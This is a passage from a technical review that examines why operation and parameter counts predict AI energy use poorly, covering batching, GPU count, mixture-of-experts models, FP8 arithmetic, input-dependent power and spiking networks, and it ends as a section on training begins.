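The paper's main result comes from a separate experiment with single requests, in which the longer context raised energy use by 17% to 18% for the models with multi-head attention and by 3% to 4% for the other two. Those small differences are not very reliable. With the same settings, Gemma used 2.33 joules per token in that experiment and 3.67 in the one shown here, where energy use rose by about 10% for both Phi-3 Mini and Mistral.

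The effect is much clearer in batches of eight. The longer context multiplied the energy per token by about 2.5 for OPT and Phi-3 Mini, but only by 1.3 to 1.4 for Gemma and Mistral. For OPT, the longer context adds only about 12% to the operations. The eight requests share each read of the weights but have separate caches, so cache reads make up more of the total.

Chkir and colleagues attribute part of Mistral's flat curve to sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. But the window can't have made a difference, because its published size is 4,096 tokens and none of the texts in the experiment was much longer than 2,000.

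Energy estimates based on operation counts can also be far too low when a model serves one request at a time. The peak-speed formula gives 0.018 joules per token for a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, but Mistral used more than 200 times as much. Gemma took as long per token as Mistral, about 26 milliseconds, despite having less than a third of the parameters. In both cases, the GPU was probably waiting for the software to launch kernels, which also slows image classifiers when they process one picture at a time.

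### Batch size and static power

Across the language models in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five without changing the operations per token. The energy per token fell quickly at first and then levelled off. For Qwen 3 Coder 30B A3B, a programming model, this happened at a batch size of around 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model running on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

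Sharing the weights is one reason for the saving. Another is static power, which a chip draws whenever it is on, whatever it is doing. The energy per token can be written as

energy per token = static power ÷ tokens per second + dynamic energy per token

where dynamic energy is the part that depends on the chip's activity. Suppose a GPU has a static power of 400 watts and each token takes another 0.1 joules. At 1,000 tokens per second, a token uses 0.5 joules in total. At 4,000 tokens per second it uses 0.2. An operation count can at best track the second term.

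The GPU may also be waiting for another part of the computer. When a model accepts video, the main processor must first convert the frames into a form the model can use. Chung and colleagues found that text with video took 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token as text alone, and text with images took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the GPU had spare memory, but the main processor could not prepare the videos fast enough to fill a large batch.

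Each step takes longer with a large batch, so users wait longer for each token, and a service that promises fast replies may have to keep its batches well below the most efficient size. Laboratory tests often run with few simultaneous requests, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that small-scale settings tend to overestimate the energy use of large deployments. Even measured energy figures can therefore be misleading if the test used a different batch size from the deployed service.

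### Adding GPUs

Several GPUs can split one model's arithmetic. The total number of operations hardly changes, but the GPUs must exchange results, and each has less work to keep it busy. In Chung and colleagues' measurements at a fixed batch size, adding B200s always raised the energy per token, and adding H100s raised it in 93% of cases.

*Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta. For single requests, spreading the model over two GPUs cut time by 40% but raised energy use by 29%. Four GPUs cut time by 61% and raised energy use by 55%.

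Adding GPUs can save energy when memory limits the batch size. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, takes up so much of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory that a single GPU could handle only 64 requests at once. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. On a B200, which has 180 gigabytes, one GPU could already handle 3,072 requests, and a second only added overhead. The operation count per token would be the same in all four arrangements.

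Newer GPUs usually used less energy, but the saving varied widely. When Chung and colleagues required the same response speed from the B200 and the older H100, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. The saving was 82% in one comparison, but the H100 used less energy in a few others.

### Total and active parameters

Choosing which count to use is even harder for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3 30B A3B stores 30.5 billion parameters but uses 3.3 billion per token. If energy scaled with total parameters, it would use nearly as much energy per token as the dense Qwen 3 32B, and if energy scaled with active parameters, it would use about a tenth as much. In the problem-solving task, the dense model used 3.56 times as much, so an estimate from total parameters is too low for the saving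 and one from active parameters is almost three times too high.

This is partly because fewer tokens share each memory read. The model has 128 experts in each layer and sends every token to eight of them, so with a batch of 128, each expert receives eight tokens on average. The GPU still has to read nearly all the experts at every step, but each of their weights serves only about eight tokens, compared with 128 in a dense model. Using experts therefore reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces data movement.

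Total size matters again when a model doesn't fit on one GPU. Qwen 3 235B A22B uses 22 billion parameters per token, a third fewer than the dense 32B model, but it used more energy per token. It ran on eight B200 GPUs, while the dense model needed one. The 235B model would still use far less energy than a dense model with 235 billion parameters, according to Chung and colleagues.

Software adds to the difference. Fernandez and colleagues compared OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total, with dense models of both sizes. OLMoE used much less energy than the 7-billion-parameter model but up to 54% more than the 1-billion-parameter one. They traced the excess to the kernel that runs the experts, which was 20% slower than ordinary matrix multiplication for one request and 63% slower for a batch of eight. Choosing the experts took very little time. A better kernel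 could narrow the gap without changing the model.

### Serving software and the peak-speed formula

The same study tested the peak-speed formula on three records of real requests. BurstGPT contains short conversations, and two sets from Microsoft's Azure cloud contain longer conversations and programming requests. The researchers grouped requests of similar length and ran each group in the largest batch that fitted on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They compared unoptimised PyTorch with vLLM.

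| Requests | Average prompt (tokens) | Average reply (tokens) | PyTorch energy ÷ estimate | vLLM energy ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurstGPT | 257 | 35 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Azure conversation | 1,632 | 106 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Azure programming | 2,511 | 23 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The formula was most accurate for the programming requests, whose prompts are over 100 times as long as the replies. Nearly all the work there is prefill, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. The setting also made the formula more accurate for every type of request, because no user was waiting, so the batches could be as large as memory allowed.

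The exact ratios depend on a questionable choice of peak speed. Fernandez and colleagues used 309.7 trillion FLOP/s, the A6000's rating for sparse weights. The rating for ordinary weights is half that, so the energy estimates should double. PyTorch would then use one to three times the estimate, and vLLM would use 18% to 37% less than the estimate. A formula that assumes perfect utilisation should rarely overestimate energy use by that much, so something else in the comparison, perhaps the operation count, may also be wrong. These ratios are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that such formulas significantly underestimate energy use, although other measurements support it well.

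The comparison between the two programs does not depend on the formula. Switching from PyTorch to vLLM cut energy by 73% for BurstGPT, 72% for the Azure conversations and 38% for the programming requests. vLLM stores the KV cache in small blocks instead of reserving one long stretch of memory for each request, which wastes less memory and makes room for larger batches. It can also use continuous batching, which adds a new request to the batch as soon as another finishes. Without it, a GPU may keep running a mostly empty batch until the longest reply is complete.

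Extra operations sometimes save energy. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This adds the small model's arithmetic and wastes some of the large model's work whenever it rejects a proposal, but the large model reads its weights once for several tokens. In Fernandez and colleagues' tests with four proposed tokens per pass, speculative decoding saved up to 29% of the energy at batch sizes of 16 or less. It used 26% more energy at a batch size of 128, where the arithmetic units were already busy.

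*Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026), from the ML.ENERGY Newsletter, reports that a year of software optimisation lowered the energy use of the same model on the same hardware. The relationship between FLOPs and energy can also depend on the task. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of language models that analyse computer code, found that FLOPs correlated with inference energy when the models looked for security vulnerabilities, but not when they looked for duplicated code.

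### Images and video

Parameter counts are an even poorer guide to the energy use of models that generate images and video. Most of these are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little in each of many steps. Every step runs the whole network, so the number of operations depends on the number of steps and the size of the picture as well as on the parameters.

Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, uses more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. They attribute this largely to Hunyuan-DiT taking 50 steps per image, compared with 28 for Stable Diffusion. Differences in design or in how well each model uses the GPU must also contribute, because multiplying parameters by steps gives Hunyuan-DiT only a third of the larger model's total.

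Among video models, CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion parameters, used more energy than Wan 2.1, with 14 billion, but CogVideoX's frames have 2.6 times as many pixels. HunyuanVideo, with 13 billion parameters, used 1.16 million joules (about 320 watt-hours) for one video of 129 frames, four times as much as Wan 2.1. An operation count that included resolution, frames and steps would account for much of this variation, because each step processes the whole picture or video in parallel, much as prefill processes a prompt.

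## Ranking 86 language models by parameters, tokens and measured energy

Most of the comparisons so far changed one thing at a time, such as the batch size or the number of GPUs, but someone choosing between language models has to compare models that differ in many ways at once. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 study by Yang and Armour, covers 86 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It tests how well two counts, a model's active parameters and the number of tokens it generates, predict the energy it uses.

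### Measuring at full load

The models come from eleven families and have between 0.8 and 400 billion parameters. Half are dense and half are mixture-of-experts models. Versions of one model in different number formats count separately. Many can run with or without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Yang and Armour counted each mode as a separate configuration, which gave 134 in all.

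Every configuration took the same seven tests, which cover following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and using software tools. Each test has a fixed reply limit, from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer gets no credit.

The researchers sorted the models into three groups by the memory they need. The smallest ran on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, the middle group on an RTX PRO 6000 with 96 gigabytes, and the largest on a server with eight H100s. The middle group also ran on three other machines.

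The test program kept 1.5 times as many requests open as the server would accept, so vLLM could always fill its batches. Sensors recorded the GPU's power during the tests themselves, so the results include the energy used to generate long replies. Yang and Armour discarded the first 10% and the last 15% of each run, when the batches were filling up or emptying. They combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of the energy for one pass through each, which keeps the programming test, with its long replies, from dominating the result.

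### Parameters and tokens as proxies

The table shows how well each count ranks the configurations by energy, with ranges covering the three groups. Guessing would put half of all pairs in the wrong order.

| Count | Rank correlation with energy | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.28 to 0.52 | about 32% to 41% |
| Generated tokens | 0.70 to 0.79 | 18% to 24% |

The share of misordered pairs for parameters was estimated from the correlation, assuming that both quantities follow bell curves. The same calculation for tokens gives 20% to 25%, close to the measured share.

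The energy a model uses on a test is the number of tokens it writes multiplied by the average energy per token. Even without the highest and lowest tenth of values, the number of tokens varied by a factor of 6 to 14 within a group and the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Parameter counts don't measure how long the replies are, and token counts don't measure how much energy each token takes.

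Reply length did not complicate Yang and colleagues' analysis of 1,200 vision models, because an image classifier runs once per image. Grouping the language models by the amount of memory they suit also lowers the correlation between parameters and energy, because it narrows the range of sizes within each group.

On the RTX PRO 6000, Granite-4.2-30B with reasoning used 27 times as much energy as Gemma-4-26B-A4B without reasoning, and scored slightly lower. Their total parameter counts differ by only about 15%, but Granite is a dense model, so it uses about 7.5 times as many parameters per token.

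Token counts account for 60% to 85% of the variation in energy on a logarithmic scale, but much of this comes from the gap between configurations with and without reasoning. Among configurations in the same mode, differences in energy per token matter about as much as differences in token count, so token counts are less reliable for separating similar models.

Operation counts fail most clearly for two Google models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B. Without reasoning, they wrote nearly the same number of tokens on the RTX 5090, but Gemma-3-12B used 23 times as much energy. It uses 12 billion parameters per token and Gemma-4-E2B about 2 billion, so their operation counts differ only about sixfold. Memory probably explains much of the rest. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model's weights fill about 24 of the card's 32 gigabytes, which leaves little room for KV caches and keeps the batches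 small.

The design of the attention layers can also affect energy use more than size does. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) compared 13 dense models on an H100, using the same 49 combinations of prompt and reply length for each. Qwen2 1.5B produced 49 tokens per joule, while the slightly smaller OPT 1.3B produced only 21. OPT uses multi-head attention, while Qwen2 uses grouped-query attention and so has much less cache to read.

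Errors of this size change which models look efficient. For each group, Yang and Armour listed the configurations whose scores no other configuration could match with less energy, 25 in total. When they counted tokens instead of joules, only ten of the 25 stayed on the lists. One of the configurations added was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which generates fairly few tokens but uses about 3 joules for each.

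### Reasoning mode and long replies

Turning on reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters or layers, so a count based on its design is the same in both modes. In 44 comparisons with the same weights on the same hardware, Yang and Armour found that reasoning used about 3.7 times as much energy on average. The median gain in score was 4.5 points out of 100, and eight configurations scored lower with reasoning.

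Both results depend on the limits on reply length. With reasoning on, the average share of replies cut off at the limit rose from 3% to 17%. Longer limits would have raised the energy further and probably the scores too. Yang and Armour reran four reasoning configurations with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. The configurations scored 7 to 25 points higher on a set of competition mathematics problems than with the usual limit of 32,000, but used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy.

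A very small model can use a lot of energy in this way. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, which reasons by default, used about ten times as much energy per prompt as models of similar design.

A token count taken after a run reflects the extra length, but whether it also reflects the extra energy depends on how busy the GPU is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two GPUs, one request at a time. On competition mathematics problems, reasoning increased the number of tokens by 75% and the energy by 76%, so the energy per token changed by less than 1%. With one request, the GPUs read about 54 gigabytes of weights for every token, and a growing cache adds little to that.

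In Yang and Armour's four reruns with a full server, however, a token in the last 8,000-token stretch of output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as one in the first. The KV cache stayed close to the memory limit throughout, but as the replies grew longer, the number of requests that fitted in it fell to between 19% and 37% of the original number. Power fell much less, to between 78% and 94% of its original level. A GPU that draws 90% of its original power while producing 30% as many tokens per second uses three times as much energy per token.

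In *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) count the shared weights and each request's cache separately. Both counts are higher for late tokens, because each request has a longer history to read and fewer requests share the weights.

Chung and colleagues found that, averaged over all the models they measured, replies to science questions with reasoning had ten times as many tokens as replies in ordinary conversation and used 25 times as much energy. Their comparison changed both the questions and the mode, whereas Yang and Armour kept the questions the same.

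For short replies, by contrast, a count of generated tokens underestimates energy use. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a 1-billion-parameter model on batches of 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens each. Raising the reply length from 10 to 512 tokens multiplied the output by 51 but the total energy by only five. Most of the energy for the ten-token replies went into reading the prompts and other fixed work, which a count of generated tokens leaves out.

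### The same models on other hardware

Yang and Armour ran the middle group of models on four machines. The table gives each machine's energy use relative to the RTX PRO 6000. The ranges reflect different number formats.

| Machine | Relative GPU energy |
|---|---|
| GB10, a small desktop computer | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| GH200, a server chip | 0.61 to 0.77 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1 |
| Two RTX A6000s, an older workstation GPU | 1.9 to 2.2 |

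The models ranked almost the same on every machine, with a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on the RTX PRO 6000. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, that corresponds to about 4% of pairs changing places. The list of models that gave the best score for their energy also differed by at most one model across the four machines.

Schwartz and colleagues preferred operation counts partly because energy figures depend on the chip, which is the main argument for such counts. The absolute figures here do vary by chip, by a factor of about four between the extremes. But for choosing a model, an energy ranking from another machine would be a better guide than a token count, and much better than a parameter count.

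The result has only been shown under similar conditions, though. All four machines used Nvidia GPUs, ran the same serving software and had full batches. The order did change between a desktop and a server when del Rey and colleagues trained five image classifiers, some of which left the GPU idle much of the time.

Part of the difference between the machines comes from what their sensors measure. The sensor that Yang and Armour used on the GB10 covers the GPU but not the memory, while the sensors on ordinary GPU boards cover both. Measured with that sensor, the GB10 used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 for the same configurations. With the memory and the rest of the chip package included, it used 1.03 times as much.

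### When energy follows parameters

These weak correlations seem to conflict with the A100 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which energy rose almost linearly with parameters (R² = 0.998). Their fitted line is

energy in joules = 28.2 + 57.7 × parameters in billions

The experiment held nearly everything else fixed. It used only dense Qwen2.5 models, all run on one GPU with the same software and number format. Every prompt had 64 tokens and every reply 256, so no model could use more energy by generating a longer reply, and the KV cache stayed small. Qwen2.5 comes in five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, so the line is based on at most five points.

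Under those conditions, the parameter count largely determines how much data the GPU reads per token. When Wang and colleagues varied the reply length for one model, it predicted energy equally well, with each extra token adding 1.72 joules (R² = 0.999). Yang and Armour compared models that differed in reply length, attention design and number of experts, and most of the error in their comparison comes from such differences.

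Even in the A100 experiment, energy was not proportional to parameter count. On the line, energy rises from 57 joules for the smallest model to 836 for the largest, which is about 15 times as much energy for 28 times as many parameters.

The departure is much larger in Niu, Zhang and colleagues' *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which measured Llama 3 models on a server with four H100s. Energy per token was 7.3 times higher for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 1-billion-parameter one. Proportional growth would have made it 70 times higher, so the growth was well below linear, although the paper calls it super-linear. The small model probably left much of the server unused, which would raise its energy per token. Parameter counts would still rank these two models correctly, but scaling up the small model's energy in proportion would overestimate the large model's by a factor of almost ten.

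### Lighter loads and the rest of the server

Yang and Armour's rankings apply to busy servers and may not hold for a model serving a single user. When they reran seven configurations on the eight H100s with one request at a time, energy per token was 6.6 times as high on average. The ratio ranged from 2.9 to 18.5, which is wide enough to change the order of some models. Active parameters were a better guide in these runs, as energy per token rose from 9.8 joules for a model with 12 billion active parameters to 33 joules for a dense model with 70 billion.

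The main figures also cover only the accelerators. Yang and Armour cite measurements from Google's services, where including idle capacity, the other server parts and the data centre brought total energy to about 1.7 times that of the active accelerators. On Luo and colleagues' server, the GPUs used 55% to 59% of the power, depending on the task. Because this share varied so little, counting only the GPUs would greatly understate the energy used by models on that machine, but their ranking would change little.

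The largest model in the study has 400 billion parameters. Larger open-weight models exceeded the researchers' computing budget, and the researchers could not measure the energy use of closed models, which run only on their owners' servers.

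## Cheaper operations: eight-bit arithmetic and spiking networks

Changing a language model's number format from BF16 to FP8 leaves its operation count the same, but each multiplication needs a smaller circuit and half as many bytes. A spiking neural network replaces multiplications with additions, which take less energy. People often estimate the saving from either change by multiplying an operation count by a lower energy per operation. This estimate can be wrong because the energy per operation also depends on the batch size, the software and the values of the numbers.

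### FP8 and BF16

An estimate that assigns the same energy to every FLOP shows no saving from FP8. The peak-speed formula shows a saving of half, because a GPU such as the H100 is rated twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16 at the same rated power. Measured savings usually fall between these two estimates, but with small batches FP8 can use more energy than BF16.

In their tests of busy servers, Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models. Each pair was one model in both formats, as its maker had released it, on the same hardware and in the same reasoning mode. FP8 used less energy in 27 of the 28 pairs, and 27% less on average. The median loss in score was only 0.15 points out of 100. The average energy saving was 31% on the RTX PRO 6000, 21% on the eight H100s and 16% on the RTX 5090.

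Chung and colleagues compared the formats at equal batch sizes and found no such consistent saving. The table shows the change from BF16 to FP8.

| Batch size | Cases in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy | Range | Median change in time between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% | +13% to +56% | +7% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% | −12% to +32% | −12% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% | −29% to 0% | −11% |

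Part of the reason is conversion overhead. FP8 numbers cover a narrow range, so the software has to scale a layer's activations to fit it, round them to eight bits, multiply them by the weights and scale the result back. The usual operation count omits the scaling and rounding, which involve little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. They also need separate kernels unless the software fuses them with the matrix multiplication. With a small batch, the multiplication may be too small for its savings to offset the overhead.

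Chung and colleagues also cite underuse of the chip. FP8 circuits have a higher peak speed, so a small batch uses a smaller share of their capacity while the GPU still draws static power. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, this is unlikely to be the main reason. The time between tokens rose by a median of only 7%, so static power should have added at most about 7% to the energy, but energy rose by a median of 30%. The GPUs therefore seem to have drawn about a fifth more power as well, which points to the conversion work. FP8 also halves the size of the weights, so a count of bytes would have wrongly predicted a saving.

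Batch size accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Yang and Armour's servers accepted up to 256 requests at once on the RTX 5090 and up to 1,024 on the RTX PRO 6000 and the H100s, so their larger savings continue the trend in the table. Their servers could also use the memory that FP8 frees, a benefit that a comparison at equal batch sizes excludes. The weights of Qwen3.6-27B, for example, shrink from 51.8 to 28.8 gibibytes, which leaves more room for KV caches and may allow larger batches.

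When Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 235B A22B on eight H100s, FP8 used more energy than BF16 at batch sizes of 8 and 16, and less from 32 upwards. A service with few simultaneous users could therefore use more energy after switching to FP8.

Software can also cancel the saving. Qwen 3 Coder 480B A35B used more energy in FP8 than in BF16 at every batch size because of a limitation in vLLM. In BF16, vLLM could split the attention work for each request across the GPUs. In FP8, it had to give each GPU whole requests, so GPUs with short requests waited for those with long ones. An FP8 model also might not use eight-bit arithmetic. The RTX A6000 has no FP8 circuits, so Yang and Armour's software stored the weights in eight bits on that GPU but multiplied in 16.

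### How the data change the energy

The energy per operation can vary even when the precision, program and matrix sizes stay the same. Much of a chip's dynamic energy goes into switching wires and transistors between 0 and 1. When a multiplier receives nearly the same bits as in the previous clock cycle, few of its wires and transistors switch, so it uses less energy than when it receives unrelated numbers.

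Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers on an A100. The GPU drew about 239 watts when all the elements of each matrix had the same value. With random values, it drew about 398 watts and ran 4% slower. The constant matrices used 12 picojoules per FLOP and the random ones used 21, which is 74% more energy for the same number of operations. On a server CPU, random values raised the power by only 19%.

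Power use also depends on the order of the values. The researchers filled half of each matrix with zeros and half with random numbers. Power was low when the zeros formed a few large blocks and rose as they were mixed more finely with the random numbers. At the finest mixture, the GPU drew as much power as it did with no zeros.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found differences in power use of up to 38% on an A100 with smaller matrices, while running time stayed constant to within microseconds. Power use fell when the matrices contained more zeros, when their values were sorted, or when all the values came from a small set. However, putting some zeros into a sorted matrix could raise power use. Gregersen and colleagues suspect that bit switching is the cause but have not isolated it. To reduce power use, they suggest reordering a trained network's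 neurons, which can leave its output unchanged.

When a GPU is already at its power limit, the data affect its speed instead. *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* (Ujeniya, 2025) found that random and constant matrices ran equally fast on an A100, but the random ones drew more power. On an A40 and a power-capped H100, the random matrices ran more slowly because the GPU lowered its clock speed to stay within the limit. Random data use more energy per operation in both situations.

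The difference in speed was larger on a newer GPU, Nvidia's B300. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) timed two kinds of matrix multiplication on it in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. Replacing random weights with zeros cut the time by 39% for the kind used in mixture-of-experts layers and by 21% for an ordinary one. They noticed the effect because two programs they were comparing ran at different speeds, and one of them had never set its weights to meaningful values. They did not record power during the test, and each result is the median of only five runs, so the power limit is a plausible but unproven explanation.

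All these experiments used artificial matrices. Two trained networks probably differ much less in this respect than zeros and random numbers do, so the effect should rarely change which network uses less energy. It matters more in hardware tests, where a tester who fills a network with zeros or constants could seriously underestimate its energy use.

### From spikes to an energy claim

The neurons in a spiking network send each other only zeros and ones, and a one is called a spike. In the common integrate-and-fire design, each neuron keeps a running total called its membrane potential. At every time step, it adds to this total the weights of the inputs that have just spiked. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and subtracts the threshold from the total. The neuron never multiplies, because each input is either zero or one, and an input without a spike needs no operation.

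A single spike can't express a value such as 0.6, so many spiking networks run for several time steps and use the number of spikes to represent a value. This is called rate coding. With five time steps, three spikes stand for 0.6. The number of additions is then

additions = MACs in a conventional network of the same shape × time steps × spike rate

where the spike rate is the average share of time steps in which an input sends a spike.

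To convert operation counts into energy, many papers use the figures for 45-nanometre chips in *Computing's energy problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014). A 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and an addition takes 0.9, so a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), which does both, takes 4.6. The papers then calculate the claimed saving by dividing the energy of the conventional network's MACs by the energy of the spiking network's additions.

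*Attacking the Spike* (2022) applies this method to a spiking version of ResNet that classifies small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It performs 0.4052 operations for each one in the conventional network, which gives

4.6 ÷ (0.9 × 0.4052) = 12.6

The conventional network therefore appears to use 12.6 times as much energy. By the same method, a conventional VGG-16 appears to use 1.78 times as much energy as a spiking version that performs nearly three times as many operations. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) had already reported an 8.87-fold saving in arithmetic for another version of VGG, but warned that memory traffic could account for most of the energy used on conventional hardware.

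### Adding the memory traffic

The calculation leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weights. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) uses an upper figure of 100 picojoules for moving 64 bits, or 50 for a 32-bit weight. If both networks fetch a weight for every operation, a MAC takes 54.6 picojoules and the spiking ResNet's 0.4052 additions take 20.6, which reduces the 12.6-fold advantage to 2.6-fold.

The advantage can disappear if the conventional chip reuses its weights. Suppose that chip uses each fetched weight ten times, while the spiking chip must fetch a weight again for every spike because spikes arrive at irregular times. The conventional network then takes 9.6 picojoules per MAC, less than half as much as the spiking network.

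A spiking network also has to read and update its membrane potentials at each time step. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) therefore concludes that a chip without multiplications is not necessarily more efficient. In *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023), detailed models of two accelerators gave energy savings that differed significantly from estimates based on counting operations.

But including memory does not always reverse the result. *Joint A-SNN* estimated that its spiking networks used slightly more energy for data movement than conventional ones but less energy in total. In *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*, Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) calculated that their spiking networks were six to eight times more efficient, using a method that assumes no specific hardware. The result depends on how often the neurons spike and how efficient the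 conventional network used for comparison is.

### When a spiking network saves energy

Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, compare each spiking network with a conventional network that has the same layers and weights but uses low-precision activations and runs in a single pass. They chose low precision because a spiking neuron that runs for five time steps can send between zero and five spikes, and a conventional neuron can express those six values with only three bits. Multiplying by a three-bit number takes far less energy than the 32-bit multiplication assumed in the usual claim, so this comparison is stricter.

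Yan and colleagues then added up the energy for arithmetic, weights, membrane potentials and sending activations between the cores of a chip. Their model assumes a 22-nanometre process, in which an addition takes 0.054 picojoules. Sending one spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 picojoules, 55 times as much. The 3-picojoule figure comes from Loihi, a chip that Intel designed for spiking networks, and is high partly because each spike carries routing information. The conventional twin can send its activations in a steady stream, at 0.25 picojoules per bit.

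With five time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if its spike rate was below about 5.7%. At that rate, an input sends 0.285 spikes on average, which takes 0.86 picojoules, compared with 0.75 for the twin's three bits. More time steps generally lower the limit. It was about 30% for one step and 8% for three, with slightly different assumptions about the weights.

This limit hardly depends on the energy of the arithmetic, which is the basis of the usual claim. Raising or lowering the energy of an addition or a MAC by 50% changed the limit by at most 0.05 percentage points. The same changes to the energy of data movement gave limits from 3.4% to 10.8%.

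Dampfhoffer and colleagues had earlier compared spiking networks with two versions of the Eyeriss chip in *Are SNNs Really More Energy-Efficient Than ANNs?* According to Yan and colleagues, Dampfhoffer's team calculated bounds on spike activity and data reuse and accounted for memory. Yan's team counts the paper among those showing that operation counts alone cannot show whether a spiking network is more efficient.

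Yan and colleagues also measured how often real networks spike. The next table uses their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The operation-count column applies the 4.6 and 0.9 picojoule figures to the measured spike rates, and the last column gives the result of their full energy model.

| Time steps | Accuracy of spiking network | Spike rate | Conventional ÷ spiking energy, from operation count | Conventional ÷ spiking energy, from full model |
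|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 31 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 14 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 9 | 0.45 |

The two energy columns compare the spiking network with different conventional networks. The operation count uses one that performs every MAC in 32 bits, while the full model uses one that has two or three bits per activation and can skip zeros. This difference and the energy used to move data turn an apparent 14-fold saving into a 41% increase at five time steps. In the full model, the spiking network uses less energy only at three time steps, where it saves about 1% and its accuracy is almost ten points lower than at five.

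Other networks gave similar or worse results. Spiking versions of ResNet-18 used 2% to 7% more energy than their twins, and a larger image classifier with ten time steps used 2.2 times as much. In transformers, the neurons spiked so often that sending only the spikes no longer saved energy. The ratio of the spiking network's energy to its twin's was roughly the number of time steps divided by the number of bits in the twin's activations. For example, a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 time steps used 3.8 times as much energy as its four-bit twin.

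Under the main assumptions, sending a spike takes 12 times as much energy as sending a bit in a steady stream, and the spiking VGG-16 used less energy in only one of 12 tests. If better hardware cut that ratio to four, the spiking network would use less energy in 11 of them. If each non-zero activation were instead encoded in the timing of a single spike, the spiking network would use less energy in seven of the 12 tests, even with the original hardware figures.

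These figures are all calculated rather than measured. The model leaves out the circuits that schedule and control the work, an omission that Yan and colleagues say may slightly favour spiking networks. It also has no term for static power, which the chip would draw during every time step.

### Measurements on neuromorphic chips

Supporters of spiking networks can cite results from neuromorphic chips such as Loihi, which keep weights and membrane potentials next to the circuits that use them and process spikes as they arrive. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites work from 2020 and 2021 in which energy use was up to 1,000 times lower than with conventional networks. *Attacking the Spike* mentions reported gains of 10 to 276 times over CPUs and GPUs. It describes its own estimates as pessimistic because they leave out data movement and chip design, which it says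 are likely to favour neuromorphic hardware.

Such results show that a complete spiking system can use very little energy, but comparing it with a conventional network on a CPU or GPU changes both the chip and the network. A GPU that processes one small input at a time uses much of its energy while waiting, so almost any low-power chip can use far less. A conventional network on a small accelerator is harder to beat, and the best of those that Millar and colleagues measured used about half a millijoule per image.

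The savings also depend on the input. The review attributes the large savings mainly to sparse spiking and to ignoring data that do not change. An event camera, for example, reports only the pixels whose brightness changes, so a still scene produces few spikes and requires almost no computation. A conventional network that processes every frame of an ordinary video does the same amount of computation whether or not anything moves. A single photograph or passage of text has no unchanged frames to skip, and a spiking network that uses rate coding still needs several time steps to process it.

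## Large training runs, where operation counts work better

Much of the energy used to serve a language model goes into rereading weights and powering idle chips. In training, no user is waiting for a reply and the text is known in advance, so a developer can keep every chip busy. Under these conditions, operation counts predict energy use well, as long as the runs use the same type of chip.

### Why training keeps chips busy

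During training, the full text is already available, so the chips can process all the tokens in a passage in parallel. The forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, as in serving, and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of about six.

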